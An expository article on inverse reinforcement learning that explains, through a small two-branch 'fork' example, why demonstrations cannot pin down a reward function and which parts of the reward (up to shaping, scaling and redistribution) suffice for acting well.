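# Learning enough of a reward function from demonstrations when the whole reward cannot be identified

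## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead starts from recordings of an agent that already behaves well and infers a reward that would account for the behaviour. The observed agent, which may be a person, an animal or another program, is usually called the expert. The expert need not act perfectly. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed only that the expert tries to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

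Learning a reward from demonstrations is useful because people often cannot write down the reward they want a machine to pursue. A reward for chess is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but a reward for driving is not. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that a highway driver weighs a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, keeps clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, may slightly prefer the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. The reward needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could state the weights with confidence. From their own work with robots and from talks with engineers in industry, they reported that people tend to adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour comes out right, which is much harder than demonstrating good driving.

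### Markov decision processes and the fork

Most work on the subject describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, the expert picks an action, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The expert then receives a reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) writes the process as a list (𝒮, 𝒜, τ, μ₀, R, γ). 𝒮 and 𝒜 are the sets of states and actions, τ(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', and μ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. R(s, a, s') is the reward for the step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The probabilities τ are called the dynamics, and the list without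 R is called the environment. In the standard version of the inverse problem, the observer knows the environment but not R.

Abbeel and Ng define the reward on the state alone, while Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it on the state and action. The form R(s, a, s') includes both as special cases.

A small process, the fork, shows how the quantities work. The decision maker starts in state S, where action 1 leads to A and action 2 leads to B. From A or B, both actions lead to the end, where nothing further happens. Leaving A gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The swapped fork has the same states, reward and discount factor, but in S, action 1 leads to B and action 2 leads to A.

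| State | Action | Next state in the fork | Next state in the swapped fork | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | A | B | 0 |
| S | 2 | B | A | 0 |
| A | either | end | end | 1 |
| B | either | end | end | 0 |
| end | either | end | end | 0 |

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it assigns to action a in state s. The return of one run through the process is the discounted sum of its rewards:

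G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The value V^π(s) is the return that a decision maker can expect from state s onwards when it follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the decision maker first takes action a in state s and follows π only after that. Each function determines the other through the Bellman equations:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ V^π(s') ]

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

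The advantage of an action, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from the starting states. Several policies can be optimal, but they share the same optimal value function V⋆, the same Q⋆ and the same advantage function A⋆. We can compute these functions by replacing the average in the second equation with a maximum over actions, then applying the pair of equations repeatedly from any starting guess. Rawat and Rust note that this always converges to the unique solution, though slowly when γ is close to 1.

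We can calculate the values in the fork by working backwards from the end. A has value 1 and B has value 0. Action 1 in S gives no immediate reward and leads to A, so Q⋆(S, 1) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while Q⋆(S, 2) = 0. The value of S is therefore 0.9, and the advantages of actions 1 and 2 are 0 and −0.9.

### Occupancy and regret

Behaviour has a second description, which leaves the reward out altogether. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action:

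ρ^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy that takes action 1 in the fork has a share of 0.1 at S, 0.09 at A, 0 at B and 0.81 at the end. Multiplying each share by the reward earned there, adding the products and dividing by 1 − γ gives the policy's return, which is 0.09 ÷ 0.1 = 0.9, as before. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under any reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses a close relative, the state-visitation frequency, which counts discounted visits to states without rescaling them to shares.

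A policy's regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return, both under the true reward. In the fork, a policy that always takes action 2 has a regret of 0.9, and one that tosses a fair coin has a regret of 0.45.

Arora and Doshi argue against judging a learned policy by the number of states in which it agrees with the expert's, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task while barely changing the count. In the fork, a policy that differs from the expert's only in S can lose everything, even though it agrees with the expert's in more states than a policy that differs only in A and B, which loses nothing. Their own measure, the inverse learning error, compares the values of the learned policy with those of the expert's policy under the true reward. It differs from regret when the expert's policy is not optimal. Both measures require the true reward, so researchers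 can compute them in experiments where they chose the reward themselves, but not for a human driver.

### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, describes it as determining a reward function from an agent's behaviour over time and a model of the environment. Ng and Russell presented the first three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. Two of the algorithms require the expert's whole policy, meaning its action in every state, while the third works from a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

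Realistically, an observer has demonstrated trajectories rather than the expert's full policy. Arora and Doshi give the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into a congested freeway and needs to predict what the cars already there will do. Recordings of real traffic on entry ramps exist, but no data set lists what each driver would have done in every other situation. Arora and Doshi's formal problem statement therefore asks for the reward that best explains either the expert's policy, if the observer has it, or the demonstrated trajectories.

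The 2024 review describes a loop that algorithms for this problem tend to share. The program starts with the environment and a reward formula with adjustable parameters, such as one weight for each feature of a state. It works out how an agent would behave under the current parameters and compares that behaviour with the demonstrations. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the discrepancy, and repeats these steps until the discrepancy is small enough. Each iteration requires solving an ordinary decision problem, which is why the amount of computation grows steeply with the number of states.

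### Three models of the expert

Predicting behaviour from a reward requires a rule, called the expert model. Most of the literature uses one of three such rules, and the same demonstrations can support different conclusions under each.

The oldest model takes the expert to be optimal:

π(a | s) > 0 only if a maximises Q⋆(s, a)

Under this model, an expert in the fork takes action 1 every time. The model does not specify what the expert does when actions tie, as they do in A and B. It also fits recorded behaviour badly. Rawat and Rust observe that an optimal policy generally picks one action in each state with certainty, whereas people in the same recorded state do different things on different days. Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices, a field called dynamic discrete choice, attribute this variation to relevant circumstances that the person sees but the data omit, which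 make a definite choice look random from outside.

A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses better actions more often, but not always. Its probabilities are a softmax, an exponential weighting, of the optimal advantages:

π(a | s) = exp(β A⋆(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β A⋆(s, a'))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. At β = 0 the expert chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows its behaviour becomes closer to optimal. In the fork, the probability of action 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9β)), which is about 71% for β = 1 and 99% for β = 5.

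The third model, maximum causal entropy, also uses a softmax, with a different quantity in the exponent:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q^soft(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q^soft(s, a'))

Q^soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + (γ/β) log Σ_a' exp(β Q^soft(s', a')) ]

The second line is a Bellman equation with a smooth function in place of the maximum over next actions. Skalse and colleagues explain that the smooth function arises because an agent with this policy maximises its expected reward plus a bonus, weighted by 1/β, for entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. Rawat and Rust show that economists reached closely related equations and the same softmax probabilities by modelling unobserved circumstances. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) remark that the model has become the standard setting for theorems about what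 demonstrations reveal. They count the entropy bonus as part of a learned policy's value when they measure its suboptimality, so their figure is a variant of regret rather than regret itself.

The two softmax models make the same predictions in the fork, since both exits from A give the same reward and so do both exits from B. They differ once later choices affect the reward. Suppose one exit from A gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0. A perfect decision maker would still get the 1, so A⋆ in state S would not change, and a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 would still take action 1 about 71% of the time. A maximum causal entropy expert would take it only about 64% of the time, mainly because the soft Q-values include the chance that the expert will later leave A by the exit with no reward.

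The choice between an optimal and a softmax model also affects how much an observer can learn. An optimal expert takes action 1 in the fork whether the reward for leaving A is 1 or 100. Under either softmax model, the log odds of the two actions equal β times the gap between their values, so an observer who knows β can calculate the gap from how often the expert takes each action.

### Why a reward and not only a policy

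A program that only needs to act like the expert could copy the expert's policy without learning a reward. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, favor learning the reward because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng repeated the phrase four years later and described the idea as a presupposition on which the entire field of reinforcement learning rests. "Presupposition" is a fair label, since no theorem guarantees that a reward is succinct or transferable.

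Abbeel and Ng's experiments show how much more succinct a reward can be than a policy. Their grid had 128 by 128 cells, so a policy had to specify an action for each of 16,384 states. The reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks a cell belonged to, and it was zero in roughly nine blocks out of ten. The six or so nonzero block rewards, together with the dynamics, determine the best action in every cell.

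The argument from transfer goes back to Russell's 1998 paper. As Arora and Doshi describe it, even a slight change in the environment, such as a different noise level in the dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still describes what the expert wants. The swapped fork is an extreme case. A program that has copied "take action 1 in S" ends up in B and earns nothing, the largest possible regret in this case, whereas one that has the true reward and knows the new dynamics recomputes its policy, takes action 2 and earns the full 0.9.

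Economists infer preferences for the same purpose. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022) of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had hardly varied, so past behaviour alone gave little basis for predicting the effect of a lower tax. The study estimated what car owners want and then computed how they would buy and sell under other tax rates. In machine learning, the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips. The model's recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

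Villin and colleagues argue for transfer more cautiously than Russell did, saying that a reward can carry over to unseen dynamics "in principle". They need this caution because the argument is about the true reward, and a program that learns from demonstrations has only an inferred one. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, in most cases even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues point out that this need not be harmful, since different rewards may still lead to the same decisions. Can a program that cannot identify the whole reward still learn the part that matters for acting well, both where the expert acted and where the dynamics have changed?

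## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Unlimited demonstrations in a known environment determine the expert's policy. Which rewards could explain that policy depends on how the expert is assumed to choose actions. The oldest result assumes that the expert is optimal.

### The rewards that make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Take a reward that depends only on the state and write it as a vector R, with one entry per state. Suppose the expert picks one action in each state, and label the actions so that its choice is always a₁. Let P_a be the matrix whose row s lists the probabilities τ(s' | s, a), and write P₁ for the expert's action. The Bellman equations then become a single equation that we can solve for V:

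V = R + γ P₁ V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R

The inverse always exists because γ is below 1. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts the rest of the proof from Bellman optimality: a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action has the highest Q-value under that same policy. All the Q-values in a state s contain the same R(s), which cancels. Only the comparison of next states remains, P₁V ≥ P_aV, and substituting the formula for V gives

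(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Each pair of a state and an alternative action gives one inequality. An observer who knows the dynamics can compute the coefficients and test any candidate reward. If the reward also depends on the action, the immediate rewards no longer cancel, but the inequalities stay linear.

In the fork, the condition reduces to R(A) ≥ R(B). Within each of A, B and the end state, all actions have the same consequences, so the inequalities there become 0 ≥ 0. R(S) does not appear in the condition.

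A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition in every environment and for every policy, because both sides are 0. Every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell used the term "degeneracy" for the existence of a large set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, and treated it as the key issue for all their algorithms.

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) describe the set geometrically. The coefficients of each inequality form a vector, and a reward fits if none of these vectors points away from it. If the vectors surround the origin, only the zero reward fits, so no meaningful reward explains the policy. If they all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, infinitely many rewards fit, even if we ignore differences in scale, and some of them make the expert's action strictly best in every state.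 On the borderline between these cases, nonzero rewards fit, but each leaves the expert's action tied with another in at least one state. Komanduru and Honorio prove that, away from the borderline, an observer who has to estimate the dynamics from finitely many samples can still find a reward, though not necessarily the expert's, that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

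To select one reward from the set, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin. The resulting program, as Komanduru and Honorio write it, maximizes the sum of these margins over all states minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards, and it caps the size of each reward. With a cap of 1 and λ below 1, the program returns R(A) = 1 and R(B) = −1 for the fork, with zeros elsewhere. The true reward in B is 0. The −1 comes entirely from the preference for wide margins, because the expert's behaviour fits any R(B) up to 1 equally well.

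### Representational and experimental ambiguity

Observing optimal behaviour cannot remove all of this ambiguity, however many environments the observer watches. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies under every possible set of actions, dynamics and discount factor. They call ambiguity between equivalent rewards representational, and this is the part that remains. They call ambiguity experimental if the rewards are not equivalent but both fit what the observer has seen so far.

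For rewards on states, Amin and Singh show that R and αR + c are equivalent for any α > 0 and any constant c. Multiplying R by α multiplies the left side of each inequality by a positive number, which cannot change its sign. Adding c to every state raises every value by c / (1 − γ), and this equal rise cancels when we compare next states. The constant must be added even to a state where the process stays forever, because a bonus that stopped there would give the agent a reason to delay reaching it.

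Amin and Singh regard these differences as a matter of units. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states describe the same incentives. They rescale every non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1 and prove that two rewards are equivalent only if they match after this rescaling. So equivalent non-constant rewards on states can differ only in scale and by an added constant.

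The zero reward needs separate treatment because it is also consistent with the results of every experiment. An agent with no preferences may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that has some. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore sometimes mistake an expert with preferences for an indifferent one. Amin and Singh require the algorithm to find the reward up to scale and a constant only when the true reward is not constant.

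Experimental ambiguity is different because further observation can reduce it. The inequality R(A) ≥ R(B) does not determine whether the expert prefers S to A, but another environment could make the expert choose between them. Each additional environment adds linear inequalities that the true reward must satisfy.

### Reward changes that leave behaviour the same

Once the reward may depend on the whole step, R(s, a, s'), the observer faces more kinds of ambiguity. Potential shaping is the best known. Let Φ, the potential, assign a number to each state, with 0 for any state in which the process has ended. Shaping replaces R by

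R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent receives the discounted potential of each state on the way in and hands the same amount back on the way out. Over a run of n steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ takes only finitely many values. Shaping thus changes the return of every run from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does on the way. For every policy π it follows that

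V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s), Q'^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s), A'^π(s, a) = A^π(s, a)

Potential shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every policy's value in state s, so the ranking of policies does not change and the optimal policies remain optimal. This holds under any dynamics, because the proof does not depend on them. Shaping also leaves the behavior of noisy experts unchanged. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions based only on advantages, which stay the same. Skalse and colleagues show that the soft Q-function of a maximum causal entropy expert also shifts by −Φ(s), which cancels in the softmax. In a process that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is a case of shaping, with the potential −c / (1 − γ) in every state.

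Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, also proved a converse: any change of reward other than shaping or positive scaling can lead to suboptimal policies unless we assume more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result that shaping is harmless back to Porteus in 1975 and credit the 1999 paper with the partial converse. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse by showing that shaping remains the only safe addition even when we know certain things about the dynamics. But the converse concerns changes that are safe across a range of environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that in one fixed environment, rewards that are not related by shaping can also fit the same optimal policy.

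Positive scaling, which multiplies R by some c > 0, preserves optimal policies but changes a softmax policy unless β changes to compensate. Doubling the reward in the fork raises the probability that an expert with β = 1 takes action 1 from 71.1% to 85.8%.

A third change, successor-state redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same:

E[R'(s, a, s')] = E[R(s, a, s')] for every s and a, averaging over s' with probabilities τ(s' | s, a)

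If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y. The expert chooses before it knows the outcome, so its choice cannot show which of these reward functions it has. Redistributing reward between outcomes in this way also allows any reward for a step that has probability zero. In the fork, action 1 never leads from S to B, so R(S, 1, B) could be a million.

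Skalse and colleagues prove that even complete knowledge of a policy's Q-function leaves exactly this much open. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

E[R(s, a, s')] = Q^π(s, a) − γ E[V^π(s')]

Since V^π is an average of Q-values, the right side depends only on the Q-function, the policy and the dynamics. The Q-function therefore determines the average reward of each action in each state, but not how that reward is distributed over the possible next states. Anything we compute from the Q-function, including an optimal or softmax policy, leaves the same ambiguity. The ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because the reward then can't vary with the next state. Because the averages depend on the dynamics τ, a redistribution that leaves the Q-function unchanged under one set of dynamics can change it under another.

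An observer learns nothing about rewards on unreachable transitions, which are steps that no sequence of actions from the starting states can produce. If no action opens a locked room, the rewards inside it could have any value.

### What an optimal expert reveals

From here on, let the reward in the fork depend on the state and the action, and count the two exits from A as one action, and likewise the two exits from B. The observer then has four unknown numbers: R(S, 1), R(S, 2), R(A) and R(B). An optimal expert that always takes action 1 supplies one inequality:

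R(S, 1) + 0.9 R(A) ≥ R(S, 2) + 0.9 R(B)

This excludes half of a four-dimensional space. The observer cannot learn from the expert's choice how large the difference is, or whether the reward comes from the action in S or from the state that follows.

Skalse and colleagues give the general answer for an expert that takes every optimal action with positive probability. Such a policy determines the reward R up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. A reward R' belongs to this family if there is some function Ψ on states such that

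E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R

Ψ acts as the value function of the new reward. We can construct a member of the family by choosing any values for the states, then giving each optimal action exactly the reward it needs to reach its state's value, and every other action less than it would need, by any amount. In the fork, we can freely choose Ψ(S), Ψ(A) and Ψ(B), along with any positive shortfall for action 2. Shaping, scaling and redistribution are special cases of this construction.

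The "exactly when" excludes the zero reward in the fork, although Ng and Russell's condition admits it. Under the zero reward both actions are optimal, so an expert that shows every optimal action would sometimes take action 2. The extra information comes from this assumption about how the expert treats ties. If the expert settled ties by habit, the zero reward would remain possible.

An observer learns less from recorded trajectories than from the full policy, because an optimal expert may never visit some states. Skalse and colleagues show that the observer then knows which actions are optimal only in the visited states. In the other states, the reward can be almost anything that doesn't make entering them worthwhile. In the fork, the optimal expert never enters B, so a reward of 1,000 for leaving B fits its trajectories as long as action 2 in S carries a large enough penalty, say 1,000,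 to keep the expert from entering B.

### What a softmax expert reveals

Cao and colleagues derive a formula for every reward that produces a given policy when the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, which they call entropy regularisation. They assume that the observer knows β (they write λ for 1/β) and that the reward depends on the state and the action. For this expert, (1/β) log π(a | s) equals the soft Q-value of the action minus the soft value of the state. Writing the soft Q-value as the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, and solving for the reward, gives

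R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' τ(s' | s, a) v(s')

Here v is the expert's soft value function, which the observer does not know. Cao and colleagues prove that any function can be chosen as v. Each choice gives exactly one reward, and that reward produces the observed policy and has v as its soft value function. To show that v is the soft value function, they take the difference between v and the new reward's soft value function. The largest value of this difference is at most γ times that same value, and the smallest is at least γ times that same value. Since γ is below 1, the largest value cannot be positive and the smallest cannot be negative, so the difference is zero everywhere.

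Replacing v by v + w adds w(s) − γ E[w(s')] to the reward, which is potential shaping with Φ = −w, averaged over the next state. So the rewards that fit the policy are one reward and all its shaped versions. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, which match the n values of w, one for each state.

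A softmax expert in the fork with β = 1 takes action 1 about 71.1% of the time. The log odds are log(0.711 / 0.289) = 0.9, which turns the inequality into an equation:

R(S, 1) + 0.9 R(A) − R(S, 2) − 0.9 R(B) = 0.9

One equation in four unknowns leaves three dimensions free. Shaping also has three free numbers here, Φ(S), Φ(A) and Φ(B), because the potential of the end is 0. The equation still holds whatever values they take. If the observer counted both exits from A and both from B, there would be six unknowns, but the expert's even split between the exits would add two equations, again leaving three dimensions free.

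The table lists some rewards for the fork. The value gap is the left side of the equation.

| Reward | R(S, 1) | R(S, 2) | R(A) | R(B) | Value gap | Fits "always action 1" if optimal? | Fits 71.1% if softmax with β = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Payment for action 1 itself | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| v = 0 in every state | −0.341 | −1.241 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
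| B pays more than A | −2 | −4.7 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| True reward times 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | yes | no |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | only as a tie | no |

The first two rows differ only in timing. One rewards the expert for leaving A, and the other for choosing the action that leads to A. For Cao and colleagues, the fundamental challenge of the inverse problem is to separate an action's immediate reward from the future rewards it makes possible. The reward in the third row is the logarithm of the policy, so it adds no information to the policy. Whether confusing these rewards does harm depends on how the observer intends to use the reward.

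Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards on whole steps, and for both softmax models: the policy determines R up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the proof recovers the advantages from the policy. The most frequent action in each state has an advantage of 0, so

A⋆(s, a) = (1/β) log [π(a | s) / π(most frequent action | s)]

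In the fork, this gives −0.9 for action 2. If two rewards have the same advantages, shaping one by the difference between their value functions makes their Q-functions equal, and the rewards can then differ only by redistribution. Observing trajectories instead of the policy adds only one more ambiguity, the rewards on unreachable transitions. Both kinds of softmax expert take every action with positive probability, so with unlimited data they visit every reachable state.

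### Why a noisy expert reveals more

An observer learns more from an expert that makes mistakes than from one that makes none. A softmax expert often makes mistakes that lose little reward and rarely makes ones that lose a lot, so the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward it loses. An optimal expert makes neither kind, so the observer learns only which action was best. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when people compare pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrating. If the comparisons have Boltzmann noise, the observer can infer how much better one trajectory is, but if they are noiseless, the observer can infer only which is better.

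The advantage holds in the limit of unlimited data, and more noise is not always better. At β = 0 the expert reveals nothing about the reward. At β = 10 it takes action 2 in the fork about once in 8,100 visits to S, so an observer with a thousand demonstrations would probably never see this mistake, whose frequency is needed to estimate the gap of 0.9. With β = 1, a hundred visits are enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.22.

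The observer must also know the scale of the noise, since log odds of 0.9 mean a value gap of 0.9 if β = 1 but only 0.3 if β = 3. Without β, the observer learns from the fork's single frequency only that action 1 is better, which an optimal expert's choice would also have shown. In an environment with several decisions, the observer would still learn the ratios between the value gaps, and so the reward up to scale and the other ambiguities.

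The form of the noise matters too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using* (2025) explains that the maximum entropy model is equivalent to a rational agent whose immediate rewards receive random shocks from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. A human expert's shocks may not have this shape, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely exactly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. If the shocks came from a normal distribution with the same variance, an expert that takes action 1 in 71.1% of visits would have a value gap of about 1.01 instead of 0.9. The demonstrations in the fork would be the same in both cases, so the observer could not tell from them which gap is right.

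## What it means to recover enough of the reward

Demonstrations in the fork cannot show whether the expert's reward comes from leaving A or from taking action 1. This ambiguity does not matter for a program that only has to act in the fork, because it should take action 1 in either case. Skalse and colleagues generalise this observation into a test of whether a data source is informative enough for a given use.

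### The sufficiency test

Let f be the function that takes a reward and returns the data that an observer would collect under it, given unlimited time. For demonstrations, f(R) is the policy of an expert with reward R. Let g be the function that takes a reward and returns what the user wants to compute, for example the set of optimal policies. If the true reward is R⋆, a sound learning algorithm arrives at some reward R' with f(R') = f(R⋆), but the data do not determine which one. The user still gets the right result if g(R') = g(R⋆). The source f is therefore sufficient for the use g if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

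f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

We can also picture the test by dividing all rewards into groups with the same f(R), which Skalse and colleagues call the invariance partition of f, and doing the same for g. The data cannot separate rewards in the same group of f, but the user only needs to separate rewards in different groups of g. The source is therefore sufficient when each group of f lies inside one group of g.

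A softmax expert's policy is enough to find the optimal policies of the same environment. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, its most frequent action in each state is optimal. A maximum causal entropy expert may take a worse action more often than the best one, but its policy is still sufficient. Suppose both exits from B in the fork give 0.5, while one exit from A gives 1 and the other carries a penalty of 10. Action 1 is then better than action 2 by 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. With β = 1, the expert nevertheless takes action 2 about 54% of the time, because the entropy bonus is larger in B, where both exits are equally good. An observer who knows the expert model can correct for this. The logarithm of the policy is one of the rewards that fit (the case v = 0 in the formula of Cao and colleagues), and when the observer solves the fork for this reward without the entropy bonus, action 1 is again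 better by 0.45.

Error-free comparisons of trajectories are not sufficient for the same use. Suppose the choice is between a certain reward of 2 and a coin toss that gives either 3 or 0. A person who compares the outcomes in pairs ranks 3 above 2 and 2 above 0, and would rank them the same way if the 3 were a 5. But the average reward from the toss would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, so the best choice would change while the comparisons stayed the same. Skalse and colleagues trace the failure to randomness in the environment. Evaluating a gamble requires the sizes of the rewards, and the comparisons contain only their order.

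Whether a source is sufficient also depends on which rewards the observer considers possible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that ruling out some rewards never makes a sufficient source insufficient, but can make an insufficient one sufficient. For example, if the observer knows that the win is worth less than twice the certain reward, the comparisons determine which option is better. Such an assumption has to be correct, or the algorithm will search among rewards that do not include the true one.

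### Ordering data sources and uses

Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g when f is sufficient for g, and say that f is no more ambiguous than g. Since data sources and uses are both functions of the reward, this relation places them all in one structure, a lattice. If we can compute g from f, then f is sufficient for g, and any ambiguity in f carries over to g. For the objects that matter most in inverse reinforcement learning, in one fixed environment, Skalse and Abate obtain a single chain:

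reward → optimal Q-function → softmax policy → ranking of all policies → set of optimal policies

Each item is sufficient for everything to its right and, except in special cases, for nothing to its left.

Other objects cannot be ranked by how much ambiguity they leave about the reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that some potential shaping leaves the return of every complete run unchanged, but any redistribution of reward between the possible outcomes of an action changes the returns. The optimal Q-function changes under potential shaping but not under such redistribution, so neither source determines the other. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone.

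### Five standards for a learned reward

The test requires a definite use, and "the learned reward is good enough" can mean at least five different things:

1. The expert's policy is optimal under the learned reward.
2. Every policy that is optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the true reward.
3. The two rewards have the same optimal policies.
4. The two rewards rank all policies in the same order.
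5. The two rewards agree in every environment.

An algorithm that only fits a reward to an optimal expert's behaviour guarantees just that the expert's policy is optimal under that reward. This guarantee is weak, because even the zero reward satisfies it. The zero reward also makes it optimal to always take action 2 in the fork, which has a regret of 0.9 under the true reward.

A program that optimises the learned reward needs a guarantee that any policy it finds will be optimal under the true reward. This guarantee can hold even when the two rewards have different sets of optimal policies. Suppose A and B both have a true reward of 1, the expert takes action 1 out of habit, and the learned reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The program will take action 1 and lose no true reward. But someone who used the learned reward to judge other agents would wrongly see action 2 as a mistake. If the learned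 reward were higher for B instead, even the expert's own policy would look like a mistake, although a program that optimised this reward would still lose no true reward.

However, if the guarantee has to hold for any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish, those rewards must have the same optimal policies. Either could be the true reward while the algorithm returns the other, so every policy that is optimal under one must be optimal under the other. Skalse and Abate prove that an optimal expert's policy identifies this set of optimal policies only if the expert shows every optimal action in every state.

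An algorithm can avoid this problem by choosing carefully among the rewards that fit. For example, it can assign a reward of 0 to the expert's action in each state and −1 to any other action. The expert's policy is then the only optimal one, so a program that optimises this reward is safe whenever the expert is optimal. But the program only copies the expert, so by this standard there is no reason to learn a reward when the environment is fixed and the expert is optimal and fully observed.

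The original fork cannot show the difference between having the same optimal policies and ranking all policies alike. It has two branches, and the exits from each state are equivalent, so policies differ only in how often they take action 1. Any reward that makes action 1 the only optimal choice ranks them by that frequency. With a third branch, two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. Suppose actions 1, 2 and 3 in S are truly worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0, but their learned values are 0.9, 0 and 0.5.

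| Policy in S | Learned return | True return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Always action 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Action 1 or 3, with equal probability | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Always taking action 1 is the only optimal policy under both rewards, so a program that optimises the learned reward perfectly loses nothing. A program that never discovers action 1 settles on action 3, with a regret of 0.9. Training on the true reward would have led it to action 2 instead, with a regret of 0.4. Even progress towards the optimum can lower the true return. If training moves the program from always taking action 2 to an even mix of actions 1 and 3, its learned return rises from 0 to 0.7 while its true return falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Skalse and colleagues consider it prudent to preserve the whole ranking because the reinforcement learning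 algorithms used in practice often are not guaranteed to find the best policy.

### Which rewards rank all policies alike

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and successor-state redistribution.

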